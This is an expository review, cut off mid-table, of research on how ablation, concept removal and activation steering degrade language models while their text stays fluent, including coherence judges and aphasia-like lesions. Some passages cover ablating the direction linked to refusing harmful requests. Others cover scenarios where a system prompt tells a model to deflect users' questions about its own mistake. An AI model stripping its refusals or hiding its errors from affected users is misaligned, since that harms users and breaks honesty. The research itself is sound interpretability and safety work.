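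(They also switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge when they changed the prompt. The old and new scores therefore don't show how much the contradiction had mattered.)

### Reasons to keep truth out of the grade

Researchers have good reasons to grade style separately from truth. If a researcher steers a model to flatter users or to answer like a cruel person, false or unpleasant answers may be the intended result, and a coherence judge that marked them down would make successful steering look like a broken model. Separate grades also make faults easier to diagnose, since fluent but wrong answers need a different fix from correct but garbled ones.

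A judge can grade style from the text alone, but it needs the right answers to grade facts reliably. Without an answer key, it may make the same mistakes as the edited model. In a smaller check of 240 answers, Razdan and Balamurugan had DeepSeek grade factual correctness separately, but only for the hallucination questions. Their prompt describes that grade as the judge's best assessment and "not an externally verified fact check".

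The design misleads anyone who reads the style score as a test of ability. With the corrected prompt, a coherence score that stays at 98 means that the answers to these particular questions were readable and well connected, but every fact in them could still be wrong. Measuring how closely coherence and accuracy move together requires tests with known answers. Yang and colleagues add such tests to AxBench-style judges in SteerScope, their evaluation suite for steering.

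### Agreement with human raters

In the human study for AxBench, which Yang and colleagues summarise, the language-model judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Five participants each graded 30 steered answers from six methods. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the humans and 0.57 between human raters.

That is a reasonable result for the judge, but neither number is high. A correlation of 0.57 means that one person's grades account for only about a third of the variation in another's ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$). A single grade is therefore weak evidence, and researchers should rely on averages over many answers. The study was also small, with 150 ratings and one model.

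Later studies give a more detailed picture:

- Xenos and colleagues had 23 people grade 296 answers from four steering methods and an unsteered model. People and judge ranked all five in the same order, and both gave the best method an average overall score of 1.01. The judge was stricter than the people about fluency.
- *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a judge with its authors' own grades for 1,200 answers, which they assigned without knowing which model or method had produced each text. Agreement was adequate for concept and fluency but weaker for instruction following. In 176 cases, the humans saw only a weak relation between the answer and the instruction, while the judge gave full marks.
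- *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.87 on 432 answers. But the human check covered only the concept grade, so it doesn't validate any judgement about the quality of the writing.

The 176 lenient grades, about 15% of the sample, matter most here because the instruction grade is the only one of the three that can detect a fluent answer to the wrong question.

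Judges that agree closely on individual answers can also disagree about what an intervention did. Razdan and Balamurugan had both Gemini and DeepSeek grade how strongly answers expressed a trait, and the two judges' rankings matched closely (a rank correlation of 0.89). Yet in one comparison of two steering versions, the first raised sycophancy by 18 points according to Gemini's grades and lowered it by 10 according to DeepSeek's. That comparison used only five pairs of answers, so it is an extreme case. Still, the effect of an intervention is often a small difference between two averages, and modest disagreements can reverse its sign. A single judge can also grade the same answer differently. In 2 of 195 pairs of identical answers to identical questions, DeepSeek's coherence scores differed, by 10 points in one pair and 20 in the other, at a setting meant to remove randomness.

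None of these human studies tests whether high grades indicate intact knowledge. Xenos and colleagues, for instance, gave people the same texts and grading scale as the judge, so the people weren't grading truth either. More raters would make the fluency grade more reliable, but it would still measure only fluency.

### Comparing each answer with the original model's answer

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from two models and then asked questions about similar topics that the models should still know. They used both an ordinary judge and a comparative one. One method they tested, CRISP, trains a model to suppress internal features that are active on text about the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, CRISP cut accuracy on open questions about similar topics from 81.9% to 41.9%, but the average judge score for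 fluency and instruction following barely changed, from 1.95 to 1.96.

The ordinary judge graded answers to general instructions, not to the questions about similar topics. It may have missed the damage partly because those instructions didn't require the damaged knowledge, as well as because its prompt didn't include truthfulness as a criterion. Either way, its score didn't show that accuracy on similar topics had halved.

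Suslik and colleagues also proposed a method called EMBER, which edits embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. It subtracts the part of an embedding associated with the unwanted concept. This could cause trouble when the same word appears in an innocent context, as "Harry" does in "Prince Harry". To find out, they had a language model write a prompt that used each edited token in a context unrelated to the concept. They gave the prompt to the model before and after the edit, and a judge compared the two answers using three labels:

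- Consistent means that the new answer is coherent and agrees factually with the old one.
- Semantic shift means that the new answer is coherent but differs in its facts or goes off topic.
- Incoherent means that the text no longer makes sense.

After Valentine's Day was removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the model still described the scent of a rose much as before, which the judge labelled consistent. When asked to define romance, the edited model described a style of music, a semantic shift from the original model's description of an emotion. When asked for a romantic film, the edited model gave an incoherent answer that ended in a repetitive loop.

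A fluency judge would have no reason to mark down the romance answer, since it reads well, and even a judge that saw the question might accept it, since a romance can be a piece of music. The change is obvious only when the judge compares the answer with the original model's. That comparison would also catch "Tn" if the original model had answered "W", and the judge wouldn't need to know any chemistry.

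The comparison also showed that incoherent answers were concentrated among words that rarely appear outside the removed concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter. Suslik and colleagues found the same pattern with methods that don't edit the embeddings, so editing them can't be the only cause.

A semantic shift isn't always damage. When the edited Gemma was asked for the main character in Harry Potter, its answer was a request for more context. The judge labelled this a semantic shift, even though forgetting was the aim. It would also label an answer a shift if the edit had corrected one of the original model's mistakes, and it would count a mistake that both models made as consistent. Two answers can also differ because the model samples its words at random. Comparing two answers from the unedited model would show how often the judge reports a shift when the model hasn't changed.

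## Ablation: which abilities fail when parts of a model are removed

A fluency or coherence grade can show that a text has become worse, but not how. Clinicians have a more detailed vocabulary for damaged language, which they use to describe aphasia, a partial loss of language ability that can follow a stroke or other brain injury. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent and sometimes abundant, but it has little content and includes wrong words and sounds, and the speaker has trouble understanding others. In Broca's aphasia, speech comes in short, halting phrases that often lack function words and endings, while comprehension is relatively well preserved.

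Wernicke's aphasia is the closest human counterpart to fluent degradation. Researchers who ablate language models use aphasia categories partly because these distinguish kinds of failure that a single perplexity or accuracy score combines. They also hope to repeat the method of neurologists, who learned much about the brain by matching the site of an injury, or lesion, to the symptoms that followed, so they call their ablations lesions too.

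### Zeroing weights in five small models

In May 2026, Roll and colleagues reported 2,528 lesions in five models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer. Attention has four such matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries forward from them. The feed-forward network has three, called gate, up and down. The partial lesions zeroed about a quarter, half or three quarters of the matrix's weights, chosen at random.

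The lesioned models answered 20 short prompts. Some required a few sentences, for example about a happy childhood memory. Others required the model to repeat a sentence exactly, answer a yes-or-no question, or pick the animal with a mane from six options. The models produced 112,426 outputs, some of them from repeated runs. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms, such as invented words, missing function words, repetition and unclear meaning.

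At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases, very short replies and drift from the topic. Roll and colleagues say attention damage affected word forms and fluency more, although false starts, one of the fluency symptoms, were about a percentage point more common after feed-forward damage.

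The failures varied widely. Asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl, one model with a damaged up matrix wrote, "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." These sentences are grammatical but have almost no content. With a damaged key matrix, the model kept repeating that the boy was pushing the girl, and with a damaged gate matrix in the first layer, it wrote only "the" over and over.

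Attention and feed-forward damage produced different symptoms on average, but the difference was small. Treated as points in space, the two sets of 21 symptom rates were 3.7 percentage points apart, about as far as one step up in severity. The difference is of little use for diagnosing a single damaged model, because a classifier given one lesion's symptoms identified the damaged mechanism only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

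The choice of weights mattered much more than their number. When Roll and colleagues zeroed all the key matrices in the first 13 layers of the Gemma model, the average reply shrank to about a tenth of its usual length. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights left the length unchanged.

The errors also varied with the depth of the lesion. Missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the very first layers, and most problems of meaning came from damage to the first half of the model. False starts and malformed words peaked a little past the middle. Lesions beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no visible effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that the early layers do the most essential work and the later layers add refinements.

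Many of these symptoms were not caused by the lesions. On prompts that asked for a few sentences, the average symptom in a group covering repetition, stock phrases and drift appeared in 33.4% of outputs from lesioned models and 32.3% of outputs from intact ones. The models always picked the most likely next token, which encourages loops. Roll and colleagues found that other decoding settings suppressed the repetition, while the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage mostly remained.

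*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced the number of symptoms by 81%. This result is hard to interpret because the symptom counts are consistent with three explanations. The tuned models may resist damage better. Part of the difference may also have existed before any lesion, since raw models are more likely to loop even when intact, and the paper reports that several did so on a simple storytelling task. Or instruction tuning may make damaged models write better without protecting the abilities behind the writing.

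### What a lack of symptoms can mean

Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, showed no symptoms after losing a single layer and could still write short, orderly answers to easy prompts. But when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices made 41% of the outputs repetitive, compared with 2% for the same damage to the key matrices. When only one layer was lost, the other layers probably compensated for it.

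Roll and colleagues also ran a few direct tests of accuracy on larger models, which can detect losses that the symptom checklist misses. When they zeroed 75% of one gate matrix in an early layer of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell by 52.5 percentage points on questions about syntax and by 30 points on questions about meaning. Similar damage to the key and up matrices changed little.

The matching test on the 7B model found no loss, but it covered only a middle layer, whereas the weak spot in the 3B model was near the start. It also had only 20 questions, so it could have missed a modest loss. A model that had begun to fail one question in ten would show no new failure on such a test about 12% of the time.

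Perplexity can improve even when ablation damages a model. Roll and colleagues measured how well the Gemma model predicted transcripts of healthy people speaking, before and after they zeroed a whole gate matrix in layer 10. The average log-probability per token rose from −11.27 to −8.54, so the damaged model had much better perplexity than the intact one. They attribute this to the lesion making the model favour very common words, which are frequent in any transcript. The intact model predicted these transcripts poorly, so the result may not hold for ordinary written text.

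Poor output can also make a model's loss look greater than it is. Roll and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read features from the activations, and lesions changed the results by less than 2%. The information the classifiers detected was therefore still present in models whose output had deteriorated. This does not prove that the skill still worked, because a classifier can find information that the model no longer uses.

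### Searching for heads that produce a chosen type of aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) reverses the procedure. It starts with a type of aphasia and searches for attention heads whose removal produces it.

The search relies on a classifier that sorts text into five classes. Three are types of aphasia: Broca's, Wernicke's, and a class that combines two other types. The fourth is healthy speech, and the fifth is "model scrambles", meaning failures such as stray brackets and mechanical loops that people don't produce. The researchers trained it on transcripts of people who retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, together with 259 examples of scrambles. It classified 83% of held-out transcripts correctly. The search then has three steps:

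1. Switch off each head alone, have the model tell the story or explain the sandwich, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen type.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until that probability exceeds 50%.
3. Restore heads, singly or in groups, as long as the probability stays above 50%. The search normally ends when restoring any one of the remaining heads would bring it to 50% or below.

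The main comparison had 42 settings, one for each combination of seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, or any aphasia). The search succeeded in 38, and the other four produced scrambles. With four newer Qwen models included, it succeeded in 54 of 66. The number of heads removed ranged from 1 to 578.

A search that tries hundreds of combinations tends to find whatever the classifier accepts, so the human check matters more than the success rate. Experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the lesioned models' answers. Some of the successes still rest on little evidence. When asked how to make the sandwich, one lesioned model replied only "You have to ask for it!", which counted as Broca's aphasia. Another, with 101 heads removed, answered that it knew the story of Cinderella and then produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

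The type of aphasia also depended heavily on the prompt. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced their intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. For the same model and task, the two lesions typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set. So the search didn't find separate groups of heads for grammar and meaning.

The damage carried over to other tasks. The researchers tested the lesioned models on two subjects from the MMLU exam, global facts and high-school world history. In the median case, the log-probability of the correct letter fell by 0.89 nats, which cut its probability to about 41% of the original value. The two Llama-2 models' scores on the world history questions fell from 67.5% and 71.7% to between 20% and 27%. Guessing would give 25%. The Qwen models' scores fell from 65–91% to 21–53%. The older GPT-2 and Pythia models scored close to chance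 even before the lesions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

These results show both how a damaged model writes and what it can still do. Each lesioned model wrote five short texts, which a language-model judge marked for 19 symptoms and for overall impairment. Each model also answered 15 short questions that tested comprehension and exact repetition. The two kinds of result diverged for the five lesions below. The judge had found no symptoms in any of these models' texts before the lesions.

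| Model | Heads removed | Symptoms per text | Texts judged impaired (of 5) | Short questions right (of 15) | Fall in log-probability on MMLU (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 → 2 | 2.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 101 | 0.6 | 1 | 8 → 2 | 2.43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 208 | 0.8 | 2 | 14 → 8 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 106 | 3.6 | 5 | 14 → 11 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 18 | 2.2 | 3 | 7 → 11 | 0.11 |

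The first row is a clear case of fluent degradation. The judge rated none of the five texts as impaired, but the probability of the correct letter on MMLU fell to about a twentieth of its original value, and the model's accuracy in world history was close to chance. Of the two Qwen lesions, the one that damaged the prose more had the smaller effect on test results. The Pythia model wrote worse but answered four more short questions correctly than before.

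These cases are exceptions, because the writing and the abilities usually deteriorated together. Of the 54 successful lesions, 50 increased the number of symptoms and 41 made the model answer at least two fewer short questions correctly. The measurements are also rough, since there were only 15 questions, exact repetition is a strict test, and nobody checked the judge's marks on these texts against human ratings. But the collapse on world history questions doesn't depend on the judge, and anyone who read only the five texts from the first model would have missed it.

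The researchers also tested whether the damage arose while the model was reading the prompt or while it was writing. They ran the intact model on the prompt, recorded the outputs of the affected heads, and inserted those values into the lesioned model as it read. The heads stayed off while it wrote. This removed the aphasia-like answer for 53 of the 54 lesions. A strange answer can therefore come from a failure to process the prompt properly, even if the model's ability to write is intact.

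Removing the symptom often did not restore the ability. When the researchers restored only one head and the aphasia-like answer disappeared, the new answer was a scramble in 80% of cases and normal in only 13%. Restoring all the heads worked better. Among the lesions where the intact model had answered normally, it removed the symptom in 40 cases, and the answer was normal again in 22 of those.

### Whether the damage resembles human aphasia

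Several studies argue that lesioned models reproduce human aphasia. In January 2026, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* argued this for two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. The researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the components by how much they contributed to that training. They then overwrote up to 2% of the components in the original model, starting with the highest-ranked.

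They measured the effect with a standard clinical test adapted to text. Clinicians diagnose aphasia when the score is below 93.8 out of 100. Scores fell steadily as the lesions grew, and fell further than after random lesions of the same size. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered "Yes" after the Broca lesion, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after the Wernicke lesion.

The comparison with random lesions is good evidence that the ranking found components that matter for language. The evidence for distinct types of aphasia is weaker. In OLMo, the scores after Broca and Wernicke lesions soon converged, as would be expected if both rankings had selected components needed for language in general. The types separated more clearly in OLMoE, where the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster. The clinical threshold also adds little evidence. The intact models scored only between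 93.97 and 94.82, so a very small loss was enough for a diagnosis of aphasia.

*Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) matched lesioned models to types of aphasia by measuring how closely their answers resembled patients' transcripts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* repeats this procedure on six models. Of the 47 answers long enough to classify, its classifier labelled 35 as scrambles, 8 as healthy speech and 4 as aphasia. The similarity measure even matched an intact Pythia model's story to Broca's aphasia. Similarity in wording is a poor test here because it can't detect failures that no patient would produce.

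*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged models that can process images and compared their picture-naming errors with those of individual patients with aphasia. The models reproduced the patients' whole pattern of errors. Damage to late layers produced invented words, whereas Roll and colleagues, who used text prompts and smaller models, found invented words mostly after damage to the first half of the layers. The effect of depth therefore seems to depend on the task or the model.

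Roll and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the resemblance. They applied the same list of symptoms to 6,000 transcripts, most of them from people with aphasia, and found a very different distribution:

| Symptom | Human transcripts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
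| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the human and model samples. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists annotated, 50 of 306 human samples fit a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model samples did.

Some of the gap in the table comes from the study's design. The human figures come largely from people with a diagnosis, while the model figures average over every lesion, including the many that had little effect, which lowers most of the models' rates. The models' repetition rates also depend on how they choose each token. But the mix of symptoms still differed when Roll and colleagues looked only at outputs with at least one symptom, and neither averaging nor severity can easily explain that difference.

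The results of the head search also conflict with the clinical pattern. People with Broca's aphasia usually understand others fairly well. With the 15 lesions that produced halting, Broca-like speech, models answered a median of only 2 of the 15 short questions correctly, and with six of those lesions they answered none. With the 17 Wernicke lesions, the median was 4. The lesions varied in size and were made in different models, so the gap between 2 and 4 means little, but the models with halting speech showed no sign of preserved understanding.

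On balance, the evidence supports using these categories to describe text, but not to infer underlying abilities from it as a clinician would. Halting speech in a person suggests that comprehension may be spared, but halting output from a language model does not.

### Ablating the direction linked to refusal

Ablating a single direction in the activations is a much narrower intervention than zeroing whole matrices or removing dozens of heads. The best-known example is ablating a direction linked to refusing harmful requests. Two studies measured the other effects of this ablation, and their results seem to disagree.

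Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On every model, MMLU accuracy after ablation stayed within 2.1% of the original. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on harmless problems from AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBEH (difficult reasoning tasks). Scores generally fell after ablation, typically by 5–30% of their original value.

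One possible explanation is that small losses compound over long reasoning, as in the earlier example of a ten-step calculation. MMLU needs only one letter per question, and the model can often choose it by recognising the right option, whereas a competition problem may take a hundred steps. If those steps are independent and the model never corrects itself, a fall of less than 0.4% in the chance of success on each step would reduce the final score by 30%. The same fall would barely change the score on a test that needed only one or two steps. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how the same small amount of damage could produce both results.

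In March 2026, researchers likewise reported that a model's reasoning after an intervention was as long as before but wrong more often.

Other differences between the two studies could also produce this contrast. They used mostly different models, and the reasoning models may be more sensitive to the ablation. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general abilities in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The teams also identified the direction separately, so they may not have removed the same one. Harder tests leave more room for a loss, and AIME has so few problems that a handful of changed answers can move the score noticeably.

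Nguyen and colleagues' own results suggest that MMLU misses some side effects of ablation. They concluded that ablation in one model, Gemma-3-12B, had removed a substantial part of its harmless behaviour along with the refusals, yet its MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of the original. Ablating a random direction also left accuracy within that range on all six models, so a stable MMLU score may reflect the test's insensitivity to small edits more than the precision of a particular edit.

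Both studies include Qwen3-8B. Testing it on MMLU and long problems after the same ablation, with and without a written chain of thought, would show whether the reasoning or the difficulty of the questions explains the difference. Until then, the long-reasoning explanation is plausible but unproven. Either way, an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that an ablated model can still solve long problems.

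### When the removed behaviour returns

All of these experiments tested a model soon after ablation, but a developer may continue training it. In a cyclic ablation experiment, researchers alternated between ablating the parts of DistilGPT-2 linked to an unwanted behaviour and training the model further. The behaviour returned, and the model's general language ability got worse.

DistilGPT-2 has only 82 million parameters and six layers, so the experiment is best read as proof that this outcome can happen, not as evidence of how often or how quickly it happens in models hundreds or thousands of times larger. The 7B model in Roll and colleagues' study tolerated the loss of a layer much better than the 1B models did, so each round of ablation might do less damage to a large model's other abilities. But the spare capacity that protects those abilities might also give the unwanted behaviour more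 ways to return.

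## Steering: how much skill is lost while the text still reads well

Steering leaves the weights intact and a user can turn the effect down, so it seems gentler than zeroing weights or switching off attention heads. But users will only turn it down if they notice a problem, and in several experiments from 2026, steered models gave worse answers in prose that was still readable. In another experiment, the prose broke down while exam scores barely changed.

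### Why a stronger push does more damage

A later layer can detect a feature, such as "this text is about chemistry", by measuring how much of the residual stream $h$ lies along some direction $u$. Steering along $v$ with strength $a$ changes that measurement to

$$(h + a\,v)\cdot u = h\cdot u + a\,(v\cdot u)$$

The extra term is zero only if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular. A stream of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and models probably represent many more features than that. Most features therefore overlap slightly with any steering vector, and the error in each grows in proportion to $a$.

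Steering can also weaken features perpendicular to $v$, because models such as Llama and Gemma rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream and half as long, rescaling shrinks everything already in the stream to 89% of its former size. The figure is 71% if the added vector is as long as the stream, and 45% if it is twice as long.

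In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspect that the residual stream is a bad place to intervene. It also carries information about facts, places and dates, so a vector computed there can pick up differences unrelated to the intended trait, and steering then amplifies those too.

Their examples show the trade-off between effect and damage on a single question. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous and asked it how to recycle household items while adding a humour vector at increasing strengths. A language-model judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

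| Strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The first step raised humour by about 3 points and lowered coherence by 33. By strength 2.5 the answer was mostly the word "like" and had also become less funny. These are single answers, but the averages followed a similar pattern. Across six personas and two models, steering a model towards an extreme persona made the text incoherent at lower strengths than steering it back towards neutral behaviour did.

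To test their suspicion about the residual stream, Izawa and colleagues looked for where the persona first appears. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they traced it mainly to three attention heads in one layer. They then steered only those heads and measured the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour on Qwen, the score was 60.7, compared with 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the feed-forward layer. Steering the heads was the best of five options in 20 of 24 comparisons. So a good part of the damage to the text seems to come from where researchers add the vector, not only from how strong it is.

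### Answers that lose relevance before fluency

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used SteerScope to compare 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Four of the methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, were baselines that don't intervene on activations. Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the answers express the target concept, and eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the instruction, MMLU accuracy, easy mathematics, social bias and refusals. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

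Yang and colleagues combine the eleven losses into one side-effect score by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results. For most methods, stronger steering increased both concept expression and side effects. Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. One of the strongest was A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method that acts at every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

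An average loss of 0.12 could include a much larger loss in one skill, because averaging over eleven metrics dilutes a concentrated loss, as perplexity does. If steering lowered a model's mathematics score by 44 percentage points and changed nothing else, the average loss would be only 0.04.

The separate scores are more informative. The table below shows how each score changed relative to the unsteered 2B model on English instructions. A judge graded all three qualities from 0 to 2.

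| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| LoReFT (learned edit in a small subspace) | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| A-PSR (learned, all layers) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| S-PSR (learned, one layer) | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 |
| DiffMean (difference of averages) | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

A-PSR lost 0.484 points of relevance, about a quarter of the scale, but only 0.068 points of fluency, about 3% of the scale. Someone who checked only fluency would have found almost nothing wrong. This is direct evidence of fluent degradation, at least in the sense that the answers became less relevant but stayed nearly as fluent.

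Compared with S-PSR, the single-layer version of the same method, steering at every layer reduced the fluency loss by 82% but the relevance loss by only 18%. This may be because many small pushes keep the activations closer to their usual range than one large push does, which helps the model write normally but doesn't stop it from changing the subject. DiffMean, which is close to the simple recipe that Braun used, lost fluency and relevance about equally. Poor writing was therefore a fair warning of poor relevance with DiffMean, but hardly any warning with the more effective all-layer method.

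Lower relevance doesn't prove that the model lost a skill. A model steered to talk about the sea may digress about lighthouses and still be able to give the chemical symbol for tungsten, and even prompting lowered relevance by 0.111 points. But the true loss of relevance could be larger than these grades show, because judges in the earlier study often gave full marks to barely relevant answers.

The gap between relevance loss and fluency loss widened when Yang and colleagues gave A-PSR instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Its relevance loss grew to 0.585, while its fluency loss shrank to 0.047. Other methods did worse on both measures. For HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate the steering vector, relevance loss rose from 0.343 to 0.721 and fluency loss from 0.156 to 0.446. The target concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, so checking only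 for the concept would miss the extra damage.

Weak steering was sometimes harmless, and some methods even improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. This suggests that some steering directions overlap with useful features, because the sign of the vector wouldn't matter if any small disturbance had the same effect.

### When accuracy and coherence fell together

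SteerScope measures relevance and knowledge on different prompts. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) instead graded the coherence of a model's written reasoning and checked whether that same reasoning led to the right answer.

The tool tested was Auto Steer, made by Goodfire. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many more interpretable features. The user describes a behaviour, such as being funny. Auto Steer then generates texts with and without that behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and returns a short list of features to change, with a value for each.

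Sprejer and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects. They ran every pairing of behaviour and question with no instruction about the behaviour, with a prompt asking for it, with Auto Steer, and with the prompt and Auto Steer together. That gave 9,576 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini graded coherence from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Llama-8B accuracy | Llama-8B coherence | Llama-70B accuracy | Llama-70B coherence |
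|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Prompting | 66.2% | 4.6 | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 73.4% | 3.9 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 79.0% | 4.4 |

Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the 8B model and 13.5 points on the 70B model. Anyone who read a few of the 8B model's answers would have noticed the loss, because their typical coherence grade was 2, which means that a reader can make out some relevant ideas but no clear overall purpose. The 70B model is closer to the hidden loss that should worry developers, because its median grade was about 4, which the grading scale describes as mostly coherent.

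Prompting's seemingly excellent result here came with a smaller effect on behaviour than Auto Steer's. On a five-point scale of how well the answers showed the behaviour, prompting raised the average by 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.56 and 0.48. It would be fairer to compare them with Auto Steer weakened until both had equal effects, but Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength.

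They also found that coherence and correctness were correlated across individual answers, at 0.302 for the 8B model and 0.307 for the 70B model, and concluded that a fall in coherence "directly predicts reasoning capability loss". But squaring the correlations shows that coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

That correlation slightly understates the relationship, because a correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can be low even when two groups differ a lot. Answers with coherence grades near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for answers graded 5. A fall in the average grade is therefore a useful warning sign. But 10–30% of answers graded 5 were still wrong, so a high grade is a poor reason to trust any particular answer.

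The scoring weakens the evidence for the stronger claim that incoherence shows lost reasoning. The models had to put their final choice in an answer tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a missing tag as an error. They report that missing tags correlated strongly with incoherent answers. Suppose that 40% of the incoherent answers had no tag and that 55% of the rest were correct. The measured accuracy would be 33%, about what they observed, even though the model did much better when it included the tag. Without the number of missing tags, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from wrong answers rather than missing tags.

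Question difficulty could also explain part of the correlation between muddled reasoning and wrong answers. Even without steering, models tend to write muddled reasoning and choose wrong answers when questions are too hard for them. The results support the claim that muddled answers were more often wrong, but they don't show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

### When the text collapsed and exam scores held

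Izawa and colleagues found almost the opposite when they ran MMLU on their persona-steered models. For five of the six personas, accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original, even at steering strengths where the models' ordinary answers had become incoherent. Steering seems to have broken the text in these cases but left the ability intact. The exception was the hallucination persona, which makes up facts instead of admitting ignorance.

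Other common checks gave little warning of the collapse. The steered text's perplexity, as scored by the unsteered Qwen model, rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence collapsed much sooner in one. On Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, fell modestly, and only at steering strengths where the text was already failing.

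(The judge used the self-contradictory coherence prompt from *Persona Vectors*, so some of the lower scores may reflect invented facts. But that can't account for a paragraph that repeats "like" dozens of times.)

Steering only the three persona heads usually protected both exam scores and text quality. But when Izawa and colleagues pushed models towards harmful personas, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did, even though steering the heads gave lower perplexity. A developer who chose the method with the most fluent output could therefore have chosen the one that did more harm to knowledge and instruction following.

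### An honesty method that cost 16 points

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep a model honest even when its instructions tell it to lie. In their scenarios, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the system prompt tells it to deflect questions. The affected user then asks what happened.

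They compared ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token, with two selective methods. Both selective methods use a simple classifier that separates honest from dishonest activations. Let $\rho$ be the position of a token's activations along the honesty direction $v$ (a vector of length one), and let $m$ be the classifier's boundary. Tokens with $\rho$ at or above $m$ stay as they are. For tokens below it, the first method, StTP, moves the activations all the way to a fixed target $s$ on the honest side:

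$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v$$

The second, StMP, reflects them across the boundary, with $a$ setting how far they go:

$$h' = h + 2a\,(m - \rho)\,v$$

The difference matters for tokens that just miss the boundary. With $m = 0$, $s = 10$ and $a = 4$, StTP pushes a token at $\rho = -0.1$ by 10.1, while StMP pushes it by only 0.8.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B are below. Honesty and coherence are scores from 0 to 100 on the mistake scenarios.

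| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
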